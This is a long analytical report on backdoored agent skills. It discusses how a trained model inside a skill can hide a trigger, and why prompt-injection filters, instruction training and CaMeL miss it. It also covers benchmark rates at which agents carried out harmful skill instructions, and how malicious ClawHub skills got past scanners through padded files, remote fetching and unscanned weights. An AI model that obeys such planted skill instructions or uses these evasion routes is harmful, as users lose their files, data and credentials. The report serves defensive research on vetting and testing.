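BA doesn't measure the quality of a skill's work, but studies that do measure quality find that a backdoor often has little effect on it. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) found that models with nine trigger words were about as accurate on clean text as models without a backdoor, and concluded that accuracy was hard to use as a warning sign.

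Zhang and Pei compared three agent models before and after adding a backdoor, using MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality. Each model's score fell by 0.07 points, and the smallest model's went from 7.89 to 7.82. Repeated runs of the same model varied by nearly as much, so a tester who had both versions would struggle to tell them apart by quality.

A backdoored skill can improve the agent's work. On seven of the nine language models that Feng and colleagues tested, the agent answered more database questions correctly with the backdoored skills than with no skills. The largest gain was on GPT-5.2, from 73.0% to 89.3%. Feng and colleagues attribute such gains to the useful part of the skills, and they also tested clean copies to separate its effect from the backdoor's. Someone choosing a skill usually has no clean copy, so they would compare the backdoored skill with no skill and see an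 improvement.

Checking answers can also miss a payload that runs during the test. In SkillTrojan, a triggered request gets its correct answer while the payload runs as a side effect. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) demonstrates the same problem with an OpenClaw skill that looks up internet addresses. The skill returned the requested information while its script deleted the agent's whole workspace in the background. It had no trigger, so every test would have run the payload, but a tester who checked only the answers would have passed the skill.

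Feng and colleagues recommend checking the outputs of tools, the order in which the agent calls them, and changes outside the conversation. In their experiment, triggered runs used slightly more tool calls than clean ones, but the difference fell within the normal range for complex questions, so counting calls wouldn't be enough to detect a triggered run.

Records from the operating system can be more informative. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested ACE, a monitor that uses evidence from the kernel (the core of the operating system), on 731 attack sessions with tampered tool servers. A scanner that read the tools' descriptions missed 615 of these sessions, and ACE caught 602 of the ones it missed. Many of the servers had unchanged descriptions but did something extra during normal work, such as reading a credentials file. Such a monitor can detect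 a payload only when the payload runs, so testers would still need a request that triggers it or makes it misfire.

### What a clean test supports

Suppose a tester records side effects during 500 requests and the tasks explain all of them. If the requests are a random sample of the user's own work, the payload probably runs on fewer than 0.6% of such requests. This is the usual 95% limit, roughly three divided by the number of tests, and it covers misfires as well as triggered runs. It still allows up to 60 runs in 10,000 requests. It doesn't apply to a user with different habits, or to the same user once they start using a new option.

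The test is weaker evidence of whether the skill has a backdoor. Suppose one skill in 100 has a backdoor that never fires without its trigger, and the trigger requires a match on two settings, each with 20 equally likely values. After 500 random tests in which no payload appears, the probability that the skill has the backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.3%. If the trigger requires three settings, the probability falls only to 0.94%. If the backdoor also fired on 1% of ordinary requests, a tester who recorded side effects would have a 99% chance of detecting it in the same 500 tests.

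For each request, the tester should record which files the skill read, created, changed or deleted, which programs it started, and which network connections it attempted, including any the sandbox blocked. Recording has to continue after the answer appears, because a script can keep running in the background. The tester should also save the exact request and its parsed settings. If an unexplained file turns up once in 500 tests, the tester can then repeat that request and change one setting at a time to find the cause.

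## Why defenses against prompt injection do not cover this threat

Few people will run 500 tests before they install a skill, so the protection built into the agent matters a lot. Much of it targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Tie and colleagues argue that this protection misses their attack, because a backdoored model inside a skill can run its payload even if all outside text is clean. Their argument is strong for defenses that examine text but weaker for those that limit what programs can do, and they did not test it on either kind.

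### What prompt injection is

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) defines prompt injections as instructions that a third party inserts into the data or environment an AI model processes, in order to manipulate the model's output or harm the user. For example, an online PDF could contain a sentence, hidden by an attacker, that tells an email assistant to delete messages. The assistant may obey that sentence when the user asks it to read the PDF.

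Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data together as text and can't reliably tell them apart. A jailbreak is a different attack, in which the user tries to get around the model's safety training.

### Filters, training and system design

Kurakin and colleagues sort the defenses into three families. The simplest is a filter, a separate classifier that checks the text entering or leaving the agent's model and blocks anything that looks like an injection. A developer can add one without changing the model.

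Other defenses train the model itself. Instruction hierarchy training teaches the model to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over text from a web page or a tool. StruQ puts the trusted prompt and the untrusted data in separate sections of the input and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the prompt section. SecAlign trains the model on inputs with an injection in their data, teaching it to prefer an answer that does the user's task over one that obeys the injection.

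The remaining defenses rely on the design of the system around the model. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan for it as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against a set of rules. An injection can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the plan. Simpler designs limit which actions an agent may take.

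### How well the defenses stop prompt injection

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks using adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defense until one gets through. Most of the defenses' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tried fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. The table gives results for seven of the defenses.

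| Defense | Type | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside data with delimiters or an encoding | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filters | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |

Attacks from a fixed list had succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time. The success rates of the adaptive attacks can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers tested different defenses on different tasks. They also gave their attacks a large computing budget and let the attacks on filters use the filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. CaMeL was not among the 12 defenses they tested.

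Newer models resist prompt injection better, but they vary widely. Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent call a harmless tool unrelated to its task. Sixteen attacking agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66 scenarios, and none of the other six models resisted in more than 10. The researchers had turned off the defenses that surround the Gemini models in real products, so these figures reflect only the models' own resistance. A model may also be more willing to make a harmless call than a harmful one.

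Checks outside the model can work better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check in ordinary application code, which examined each response before the user received it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

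These results all measure how well the defenses stop prompt injection, which is what they were built to do. The argument that they don't protect against backdoors would apply equally to a filter that caught every injection.

### A triggered request and each defense

The argument has three premises:

1. The defenses guard the text that reaches the agent's main model.
2. The backdoor's condition and payload are inside the installed skill.
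3. The trigger is ordinary data and contains no instruction.

If all three are true, a defense that examines text has nothing to detect. In the study's sample of a triggered request to the note-cleanup skill, for example, the user pastes in work notes and asks for the preset "compact-v3" with "keep-short" headings. The sample of an ordinary request is identical except that the preset is "minimal".

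A filter that checks the request will find some commands, because the notes include reminders to call a vendor and to send an invoice draft to finance. An oversensitive filter might flag these reminders, but they occur in both requests. To block only the triggered request, the filter would have to flag the word "compact-v3", which is an option the skill openly offers.

A model with an instruction hierarchy will treat the request as coming from the user, who is entitled to choose a preset. If StruQ or SecAlign works as intended, the model will also treat the notes as data and not send the invoice. It will then correctly pass the notes and both settings to the skill, which is enough to activate the backdoor.

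Suppose an agent using CaMeL treats the skill as a tool with fixed inputs. The plan has one step, cleaning up the notes with the chosen settings, and every value in it comes from the user, so CaMeL allows the call. The skill's classifier then gives the settings a high score, and the payload runs. CaMeL checks the call and the data that goes into it, but not the code that runs inside the tool.

Under Kurakin and colleagues' definition, this attack is not prompt injection, because no third party has put an instruction into the data. Defenses against prompt injection therefore haven't malfunctioned when they miss it.

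### Defenses that limit actions

Filters and training guard text, but some system designs instead limit the agent's actions, which can stop harm whatever caused it. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is not allowed to delete files from the command line. Even if an injection gets past every other defense, the agent can't carry out the deletion.

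The same rule would stop a backdoor whose payload needed the agent to make that call. In BadSkill, the skill's own code carries out the payload. Once the agent makes the permitted call to run the script, the script can delete a file without another tool call, so a rule about the agent's tools cannot block the deletion.

To stop the payload, the limit must also apply to the script. For instance, the operating system could let the script write only to the file that holds the cleaned-up notes. This would have blocked the study's payload, which writes a separate marker file, even if nobody knew the trigger. The response check that let no secrets through has a similar gap. It covers only what the model sends to the user, so a script with network access could bypass it by sending data elsewhere.

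Some payloads need no permission beyond what the skill already has. A backdoored note-cleanup skill could drop a deadline from the notes or change a figure, and a limit on actions would not stop it, because the skill is allowed to return edited notes. Setting the right limit is also difficult. Li and colleagues point out that a skill doesn't have to declare which resources it needs, so neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a given sandbox is strict enough.

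Tie and colleagues conclude that safeguards on prompts and actions are not sufficient on their own once skills can include trained models. Their conclusion about prompts follows from how the attack works, but their conclusion about actions is too broad, because a limit that applies to the skill's scripts would stop many payloads, including the one in their experiment.

### What the agent's model can see

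In BadSkill, the backdoor is inside the skill, and the agent's main model normally sees neither the trigger condition nor the payload.

An agent that can read files can open a script before running it. A cautious model might then notice a branch unrelated to cleaning up notes and refuse to continue. This cannot happen in the BadSkill simulation, because its main model only chooses the skill.

The output of a script is another exception. If the payload needs one of the agent's own tools, such as the user's email account, the script could return a message with an instruction to forward a file. The main model would receive that message as text from a tool, so it would be a prompt injection. A filter could flag it, and a model with an instruction hierarchy should ignore it, although the results above show that neither is certain. A payload that runs entirely inside the script does not need to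 send such a message.

When a backdoor is written in SKILL.md, by contrast, the main model reads both the condition and the instruction attached to it. Defenses against prompt injection therefore receive the text, but they are poorly suited to judging it. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Skill-Inject* that most of these defenses look for instructions in places that should contain only data. A skill file consists of instructions, so finding one there is no sign of an attack. A defense would have to judge whether the instruction is harmful, which often depends on the task and the user's own rules.

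CaMeL has a related problem because it fixes the agent's steps in advance from the user's request, but a skill is meant to supply steps that the user didn't know or didn't want to write out. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) makes the same objection and adds that detectors based on a model's internal activity react to a skill's legitimate commands as readily as to malicious ones.

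### Tests with malicious skill instructions

Two benchmarks measure how often agents follow harmful instructions in skills. Schmotz and colleagues added such instructions to 23 skills and paired them with tasks to make 202 test cases. In 76 cases the instruction was plainly harmful, such as one to encrypt the user's files and delete the originals. In the other 126, whether it was harmful depended on the circumstances. For example, a PowerPoint skill included an instruction to back up every presentation to an outside server, which is fine if the user's company runs the server.

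When no rule settled the matter, agents carried out 41% to 79% of the ambiguous instructions, depending on the model. These figures are hard to judge, since following an ambiguous instruction isn't always wrong. The results are clearer for plainly harmful instructions, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 68.3%.

The researchers also tried warning the agent with a system prompt rule that prohibited the action, which reduced the average rate for three models from 46.8% to 26.1%. When the attacker could also add a sentence to the skill's description, the rate rose to 43.7% despite the warning. An instruction hierarchy should protect a system prompt rule from lower-ranked text, but skill descriptions are also in the system prompt, so the attacker's sentence had the same apparent rank as the rule.

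In *SkillHarm*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark with newer models. It has 879 attacks on 71 skills, covering 12 kinds of harm, from leaking data to corrupting the system. In 687 attacks, the harmful content is active as soon as the user installs the skill. In the other 192, the first task only makes a hidden change to the skill, and the harm comes when the agent uses the skill again.

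| Agent software and model | Success rate, active from installation | Success rate, active on a later task | Share of attacks active from installation that the agent openly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 9.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 51.6% | 25.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 69.3% | 2.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 65.6% | 4.6% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 45.8% | 0.6% |

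The benchmark also covers three open-weight models, against which attacks active from installation succeeded 48.8% to 53.9% of the time. Most of the models had already been trained against prompt injection, so that training doesn't carry over well to skills.

Even the low rates are partly due to luck, because in many failed attacks the agent never used the file that held the harmful content. When only the runs in which the agent used that file are counted, the rate for Opus 4.7 rises from 27.4% to 41.3%, and the rate for attacks active on a later task rises from 9.4% to 41.5%.

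Ning and colleagues also tried warning agents that skills might contain malicious content. The attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against nearly all the agents. The researchers ran this test on attacks that had already proved effective, so the figure overstates the typical risk, but it shows that a general warning is not enough to stop these attacks.

The benchmarks don't measure the threat in BadSkill. Neither includes a skill with its own backdoored model. Most of the attacks also lack a trigger, because Ning and colleagues required that ordinary use of a skill set them off.

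The closest evidence in these studies concerns scripts. Schmotz and colleagues compared instructions written out in SKILL.md with the same kinds of attack hidden in a script that SKILL.md told the agent to run. Using a script raised the success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for ambiguous attacks and from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful ones. They explain that the model often ran the script without checking it, and Ning and colleagues report the same behavior in their agents.

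This supports one step of the argument about BadSkill, whose payload is also in code. A main model could in principle read that code and refuse to run it, but the agents in both benchmarks often did not read such code. If the skill bundles a model, even reading the script would not reveal the trigger.

### Settings as triggers

All eight BadSkill triggers are ordinary data. Each is a set of values that the user chooses, and none contains an instruction to a model. An attacker has no reason to include one, because the classifier responds to any combination of values it has learned. A filter with a list of known triggers wouldn't help for long either, since each new skill can have its own.

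The premise is weaker if the user doesn't choose the values. In the attack by Sui and colleagues, for example, the trigger can come from the skill's example prompts or from text that a tool returns. A third party has then inserted the trigger into the agent's data, as in a prompt injection, but the trigger is an ordinary phrase rather than an instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would still miss it.

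CaMeL could do better in this case because it tracks where each value came from. A rule could allow the agent to pass settings to a skill only if they came from the user. This rule would block a trigger from a web page, but not one that the user copied from the skill's own examples.

### The missing experiment

Tie and colleagues state that they did not evaluate any defense and that detection and mitigation remain open questions. Their claim that clean inputs don't help is therefore deduced from the attack's design. The deduction very likely holds for filters, because the two sample requests differ only in the name of a preset. It is less certain for an agent whose main model can read the skill's files, because that model might refuse to run the skill.

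Researchers could test this directly by installing the backdoored skills in a real agent, sending the same triggered requests with and without each defense, and comparing the attack success rates. If the argument is right, filters and training against injections should make almost no difference for skills that the agent runs, while restricting the scripts should prevent the marker file from being created. Researchers could also measure how often an agent reads a skill's code before running it and what it does when it finds the unexplained branch.

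No later study appears to have run such a test. Ning and colleagues list BadSkill in their comparison of earlier work but did not run its skills. Sui and colleagues tested their own backdoor against detectors and a monitor of the agent's behavior, but that backdoor does not use a bundled model. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) moved the harmful instructions from a skill's text into its images, where scanners mostly missed them, but those instructions still have to reach the agent's main model to work.

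## What skill vetting checks and what it misses

Agents often run a skill's scripts without reading them, so the best time to stop a backdoored skill is before anyone installs it. That is the main purpose of vetting, the checks that marketplaces, security companies and users make on a skill. The best-documented case is ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Its checks have caught many skills with ordinary malware, but OpenClaw doesn't describe any check on what a bundled model has learned.

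### ClawHub's first attackers

In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on the ClawHub marketplace, under the rules in OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026). The marketplace hid any skill that more than three users reported. A week-old account provides almost no information about its owner, and users have to notice a problem before they can report it, often after installing the skill.

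Attackers soon began publishing malicious skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by the security company Koi that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. Koi later raised the total to 824 as the marketplace grew. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analyzed from the first few weeks carried malicious payloads, according to Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks.

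Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, manually confirmed 76 malicious skills. All of them contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. Commonly, the installation instructions told the agent to first install another program, which was the malware, often an infostealer that collects passwords and other credentials. At least one attacker automatically generated more than 40 near-identical skills. These campaigns used ordinary malware and deceptive instructions, not backdoored models.

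The published counts of malicious skills differ widely:

| Count by | Date (2026) | Skills examined | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Early in the year | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) |
| ClawHub's automated review | 31 May | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | July and August | 6,309 on two marketplaces | 206 (3.3%) |

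These figures don't show a trend, because each count used a different standard (and the two results of 206 match by coincidence). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to review every skill their scanner flagged, so 76 is a minimum. ClawHub had already removed many malicious skills by the end of May. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were hacking tools whose authors openly published them as such.

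### From upload to installation

When an author uploads a skill, ClawHub checks that the author's access token is valid for the chosen account. It also validates the name, version, metadata and files, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*. These checks establish which account published the skill and prevent people from publishing under an account they don't control. They don't establish who the author is or whether the author has described the skill honestly.

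OpenClaw added a malware check in February 2026 in partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packed each skill into a ZIP file and computed its hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If VirusTotal had no earlier analysis under that hash, ClawHub uploaded the whole package. A language model then summarized what the skill's code did. ClawHub automatically approved skills that the model judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. OpenClaw also planned to rescan every active skill daily.

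A clean result means no engine recognized known malware and the language model flagged nothing. OpenClaw acknowledged that a harmful instruction in plain language has no virus signature to match. A newly trained model would have no match either, because its hash would not be in any database.

Static analysis examines the files without running them. ClawHub's static scanner looks for patterns such as dangerous commands, access to credentials, passwords written into the code and downloads from untrusted sources. It could detect a payload that uses one of these patterns, but BadSkill's payload writes a small file, which benign scripts routinely do.

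Next, a language model reviews the skill. In June 2026, ClawHub's version, ClawScan, used an OpenAI coding agent to weigh the scanners' results together with the skill's metadata and moderation history. OpenClaw had by then added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that combines fixed rules with a language model. SkillSpector looks for hidden instructions, excessive access, and differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behavior. Its findings don't block a skill by themselves.

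Of these checks, a language model review has the best chance of catching a BadSkill package, because it could flag the unexplained branch in the code. Nobody has published a test of this. Feng and colleagues report that two guard models, which screen content for safety, let through nearly all of the SkillTrojan samples, whose backdoors are in a skill's scripts.

Running a skill in a sandbox could show what it does, not just what its files contain. But according to a ClawHub audit page from May 2026, ClawScan does not execute the skill. OpenClaw's later description of the audits does not list a sandbox run either.

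Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all the skills in their sample in a sandbox, usually once each. Half of the skills appeared able to run shell commands, but the researchers saw only about one in twelve do so. They also found a group of skills with a setup script that no other file mentioned, so the sandbox run never started it. A single run executes only part of a skill's code and would almost never include the settings that trigger a backdoor.

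After a skill is published, ClawHub relies partly on signed-in users to report malicious or misleading listings. It can then hide listings or ban publishers, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. ClawHub also checks daily for signs of abuse by publishers. But users have nothing to report if their requests never trigger a backdoor, and they may not notice if they do trigger it.

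Most skills also show little sign that anyone has examined them. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 77.9% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June had neither a star nor a comment. Download counts are a poor substitute for stars and comments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate them, and saw malicious skills gain significant downloads before ClawHub removed them.

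### What still got through

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks, and found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. Two installed infostealers using much the same trick as the February attacks. ClawHub's audit had passed one of these two and was still pending for the other.

The third skill had a README file containing 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files, and VirusTotal reported this one as clean. Another security company, JFrog, had disclosed the skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. The last two skills were financial schemes. One fetched a list of products from its publisher's website each time it ran and recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency so its operator could profit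 from the launch of a new token.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Five cases are too few to estimate how many malicious skills the checks missed, but they show that even a familiar attack could get past the checks.

ClawHub's checks have changed since then. As of late November 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes an audit page that combines SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner, and ClawScan's risk analysis. A.I.G searches a skill's instructions for vulnerability patterns and supplies evidence to ClawScan, but it can't block a skill on its own.

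The November list no longer includes VirusTotal, though its scans may still be running. In July, OpenClaw showed VirusTotal's results on the audit page as supporting information beside ClawScan's analysis. If the scans have stopped, ClawHub has lost the scanner that flagged most of the skills it judged malicious in May.

A skill gets the status "Pass" if the audit finds no visible issue above low risk. OpenClaw warns that this doesn't guarantee the skill is safe. It also hides low-confidence findings from the public page.

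It is not fully clear whether every skill must pass vetting before anyone can install it. OpenClaw announced in June that each skill goes through a verification gate before publication. In its July publishing guide, OpenClaw says only that new releases may stay out of normal install and download pages until review finishes. Pandey and colleagues, who scanned skills in July and August, found no documented requirement for review before publication.

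### Scanners that flag different skills

Koc and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, compared three of ClawHub's scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 skills. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 of them (49%), VirusTotal 5,225 (8%) and the static scanner 4,434 (7%). The table shows how often two scanners flagged the same skill. The last column, calculated from these totals, gives the highest possible overlap for each pair, which would occur if the scanner with more flags had flagged every skill that the other did.

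| Pair of scanners | Skills both flagged | Share of skills that either flagged | Highest share possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 15.9% |
| Static scanner and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| Static scanner and VirusTotal | 586 | 6.5% | 84.9% |

Koc and colleagues emphasize how small the overlaps are. SkillSpector's overlaps with the other two scanners are small partly because it flagged so many skills. It still flagged 63% of the skills on VirusTotal's list and 79% of those on the static scanner's, compared with the 49% expected by chance. The disagreement between VirusTotal and the static scanner is more striking, because their lists are similar in length but have very little in common.

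Only 468 skills had flags from all three scanners. Of the skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had flags from just one scanner, and in 91% of those cases that scanner was SkillSpector.

The scanners check for different things, so some disagreement is expected. ClawScan classified 206 skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them, and SkillSpector 14. ClawScan received VirusTotal's results before producing its own, so the larger overlap doesn't show that VirusTotal is more accurate. Koc and colleagues had not yet compared the scanners' results with human judgments, and they recommend using several kinds of check together.

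Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners with human reviewers. Two reviewers with experience in software security examined 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged 69 skills as needing human review, a broader standard than malice because a privacy problem could be enough. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Xiong and Zhang estimated that the three scanners caught between 21.7% and 61.1% of the skills that people would flag.

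Those rates cover only 276 skills that had not changed between March and June and had complete files in an archive. The rates for ClawHub as a whole could be quite different. Even so, the results from this sample are a reason not to rely on any one scanner. Xiong and Zhang also found that a majority vote among the three scanners was not a reliable substitute for human judgment.

Developers have reported much better results for their own scanners. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report detection rates of 90% to 100% for their most serious categories. However, they measured these rates on 76 confirmed malicious skills that they had found by reviewing skills the same scanner had flagged, so the test excluded any malicious skills the scanner had missed. Liu and colleagues report that their scanner found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills in a hand-labeled sample, but many of those vulnerabilities were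 careless coding, not attacks.

A scanner can also give different results when run twice on the same skill. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, 84% received the same verdict. Most of the changes were in skills already under suspicion, but two went from benign to flagged.

The same researchers read every file in 140 skills chosen at random from those judged benign and found no missed threats. With 95% confidence, this means at most about 2.1% of the benign verdicts were wrong. Up to about 125 of the 5,971 skills judged benign could therefore still be threats, compared with the 338 that the scan flagged as malicious or suspicious.

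This is good evidence that the scan rarely missed attacks a careful reader would recognize, but it is weaker evidence about backdoored models, because no reader could find their triggers in the weights.

### What skills declare

A reviewer could compare what a skill does with what its author says it needs. Authors can list these needs in the standard's allowed-tools field, but most leave it empty. Of the 6,061 skills with readable metadata in Pandey and colleagues' sample, 770 (12.7%) declared any tools. Of those, 457 (59%) had files that appeared able to do more than the skill declared.

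Skill authors on ClawHub declared tools about twice as often as those on skillsmp, the other marketplace in the study, but 88% of the declarations on ClawHub were incomplete, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

The field is only for approving tools in advance and cannot be used to declare access to passwords or environment variables (settings that programs read from the operating system, often including access keys). An incomplete list is therefore not necessarily a sign of deception. OpenClaw has its own metadata fields for environment variables and required programs, and its audit flags a skill if the code uses an access key that is not listed in the metadata.

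Declarations like these can expose a payload that needs unexpected access, such as code that reads passwords in a note-cleanup skill. They reveal less when the payload needs the same access as the skill's normal work. The note-cleanup skill could truthfully declare that it reads and writes files, and that declaration would also cover writing BadSkill's marker file.

### Changes after approval

An audit applies to the files that a marketplace scanned, but the skill may depend on other files that can change later. Of the 6,309 skills that Pandey and colleagues examined, 2,871 declared a dependency, which is other software that the skill needs. In 2,830 of these, at least one dependency had no fixed version, so a later installation could fetch different code from what a reviewer saw. The researchers also found 75 skills that depend on a host that someone else might be able to take over.

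A skill can also fetch instructions or code each time it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found this in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and 21% of the skills they had confirmed as malicious. After its own test in June 2026, the company AIR claims that passing review does not guarantee how a skill will behave later.

Daily scans can detect a change in the package itself, but the package stays the same when only the remote content changes.

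### Whether a marketplace accepts model weights

In June 2026, OpenClaw's *Skill format* limited ClawHub skills to text-based files. This excluded the safetensors files that BadSkill used and other binary formats for model weights. By late November, *Skill format* allowed regular files of any type, so an author can now include a weight file if the whole skill is no larger than 50 megabytes.

That limit excludes every model in the BadSkill study. The smallest, at 1.9 gigabytes, is about 38 times the limit. Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, but not by enough:

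| Storage per parameter | Size of BadSkill's smallest model | Largest model that fits in 50 MB |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes | About 1.9 GB | 12.5 million parameters |
| 2 bytes | About 1 GB | 25 million parameters |
| Half a byte | About 250 MB | 100 million parameters |

ClawHub's package size limit doesn't rule out the attack. The note-cleanup example needed only three weights, and a package could hold a classifier with several million, far too many for a reviewer to read. Tie and colleagues didn't test a classifier that small, so its reliability is unknown, but such a simple task probably doesn't need hundreds of millions of parameters.

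A skill scanner sold by Palo Alto Networks accepts packages of up to 100 megabytes compressed and 500 megabytes uncompressed, according to the company's *Prepare a Skill Package for Upload*. BadSkill's smallest model would also be too large for this scanner. Skillsmp lists skills from public code repositories, so ClawHub's limit does not apply to them.

An author can also leave the model out of the package and have the skill download it after installation. ClawHub lets a skill list software for the agent to install from any of four package systems, and a skill's own script could download the model's weights the first time it runs. The marketplace would then scan the script and the download address but not the model, and the author might be able to replace the model after the audit. A sandbox without network access would block the download, but it would also stop harmless skills from downloading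 their models.

### Whether scanners examine the weights

OpenClaw states that its security scanners receive the complete package, including non-text files. But a scanner may not be able to interpret every file it receives, and OpenClaw's documentation does not describe how any of its scanners handles model weights.

One problem a scanner could look for in a weight file is an unsafe file format. Some older weight files use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads the file, and a scanner can look for that code. BadSkill's main model would correctly pass this check because it is a safetensors file, and that format is safe.

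The other problem is that the backdoor is learned behavior, such as giving a high score to one combination of settings. An antivirus engine has no signature for this. Static analysis and language model reviews work on code and text, but the model's weights are a long list of numbers. Finding the backdoor would require testing the model itself, which the next section covers. None of the checks OpenClaw describes includes such tests.

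The A.I.G scanner can't read compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent releases a fix. OpenClaw lists no similar rule for weight files. Rejecting every skill that contains weight files would be crude, since a legitimate skill may need a small classifier, but a marketplace could at least require authors to explain why they included a model.

ClawScan's review includes a list of the skill's files, so it might detect a large model that the skill's stated purpose doesn't require, even without inspecting the weights.

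### How common model-bearing skills are

No published study appears to have counted the skills that include or download a trained model, so the number with a backdoored model is also unknown. None of the campaigns described above used a backdoored model.

Data on ClawHub suggest that its skills bundled no large models in the spring of 2026. Of the 67,453 skills that Koc and colleagues collected on 31 May, 13,255 (19.7%) had exported files other than SKILL.md. Those files totaled 278.9 megabytes, about one-seventh the size of BadSkill's smallest model. But the marketplace accepted only text files shortly after that date, and probably on it too, so these data are weak evidence of what skill authors have uploaded since the rule changed. They also exclude models that a skill downloads.

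Pandey and colleagues recorded a risk in 22 of their 6,309 skills because some of the content could not be inspected. That content could include weight files or any other unreadable files, so 22 is not a count of models.

Researchers could get a rough count of skills that include or load models by searching for weight files, model-loading code, and downloads from model-hosting sites. They would have to repeat the search now that ClawHub accepts binary files. Attackers may have had little reason to train a model so far, since a fake installation step was still getting past ClawHub's checks in May.

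## Ways to detect or contain a backdoored skill

The checks ClawHub describes cover a skill's text and code, so they can miss a trigger that exists only in a model's weights. Marketplaces and careful users can also test the skill systematically, inspect the model, ask for a signed record of where the model came from, and restrict what the skill can do. Restrictions limit the damage even if testing and inspection miss the backdoor.

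### Covering every pair of settings

Random tests repeat some combinations of settings and miss others, so trying every combination once can take fewer tests. For skills with three or more settings, a covering array can reduce the number further. In its simplest form, this is a set of tests that includes every pair of values from different settings at least once.

Suppose the note-cleanup skill had five presets, four heading modes and three bullet styles. (The presets below come from the BadSkill study, but the bullet styles and all the heading modes except "keep-short" are invented.) There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations, but 20 tests cover every pair of options from different settings. Each cell in this table is one test, and the word in it is the bullet style to use.

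| Preset | keep-short | keep-long | merge | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compact-v3 | dash | dot | number | dash |
| compact-v2 | dot | number | dash | dot |
| minimal | number | dash | dot | number |
| plain | dash | dot | number | dash |
| brief-grid | dot | number | dash | dot |

The table has one cell, and so one test, for each of the 20 pairs of preset and heading mode. Each row and each column contains all three bullet styles, so the tests also pair every bullet style with every preset and every heading mode. A shorter list would miss some pairs, because each test covers only one pair of preset and heading mode. The first cell contains the skill's actual trigger, "compact-v3" with "keep-short".

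If the trigger also required a particular bullet style, these 20 tests would include only a third of the possible triggers, and covering them all would take all 60 tests. The reduction in tests is larger when a skill has more settings. Five settings with four values each have 1,024 combinations, but 16 tests can cover every pair of values and 64 can cover every group of three.

Software testers use covering arrays because ordinary bugs usually depend on only a few settings. BadSkill's triggers depend on three at most. But an attacker who knew that reviewers covered every group of three settings could choose a trigger with four. Four-setting triggers worked less well in BadSkill, but Zhang and Pei's results suggest that more training examples might fix that.

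A covering array also needs a complete list of values for each setting, which free-form fields don't have. The unit converter accepts any number, and a tester has no reason to try 1729. The notes are also free-form. In BadSkill, the parser passes them to the classifier along with the two settings, so an attacker could make the trigger depend on a word in the notes. The trigger could also depend on something outside the request, like the system date in Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoors.

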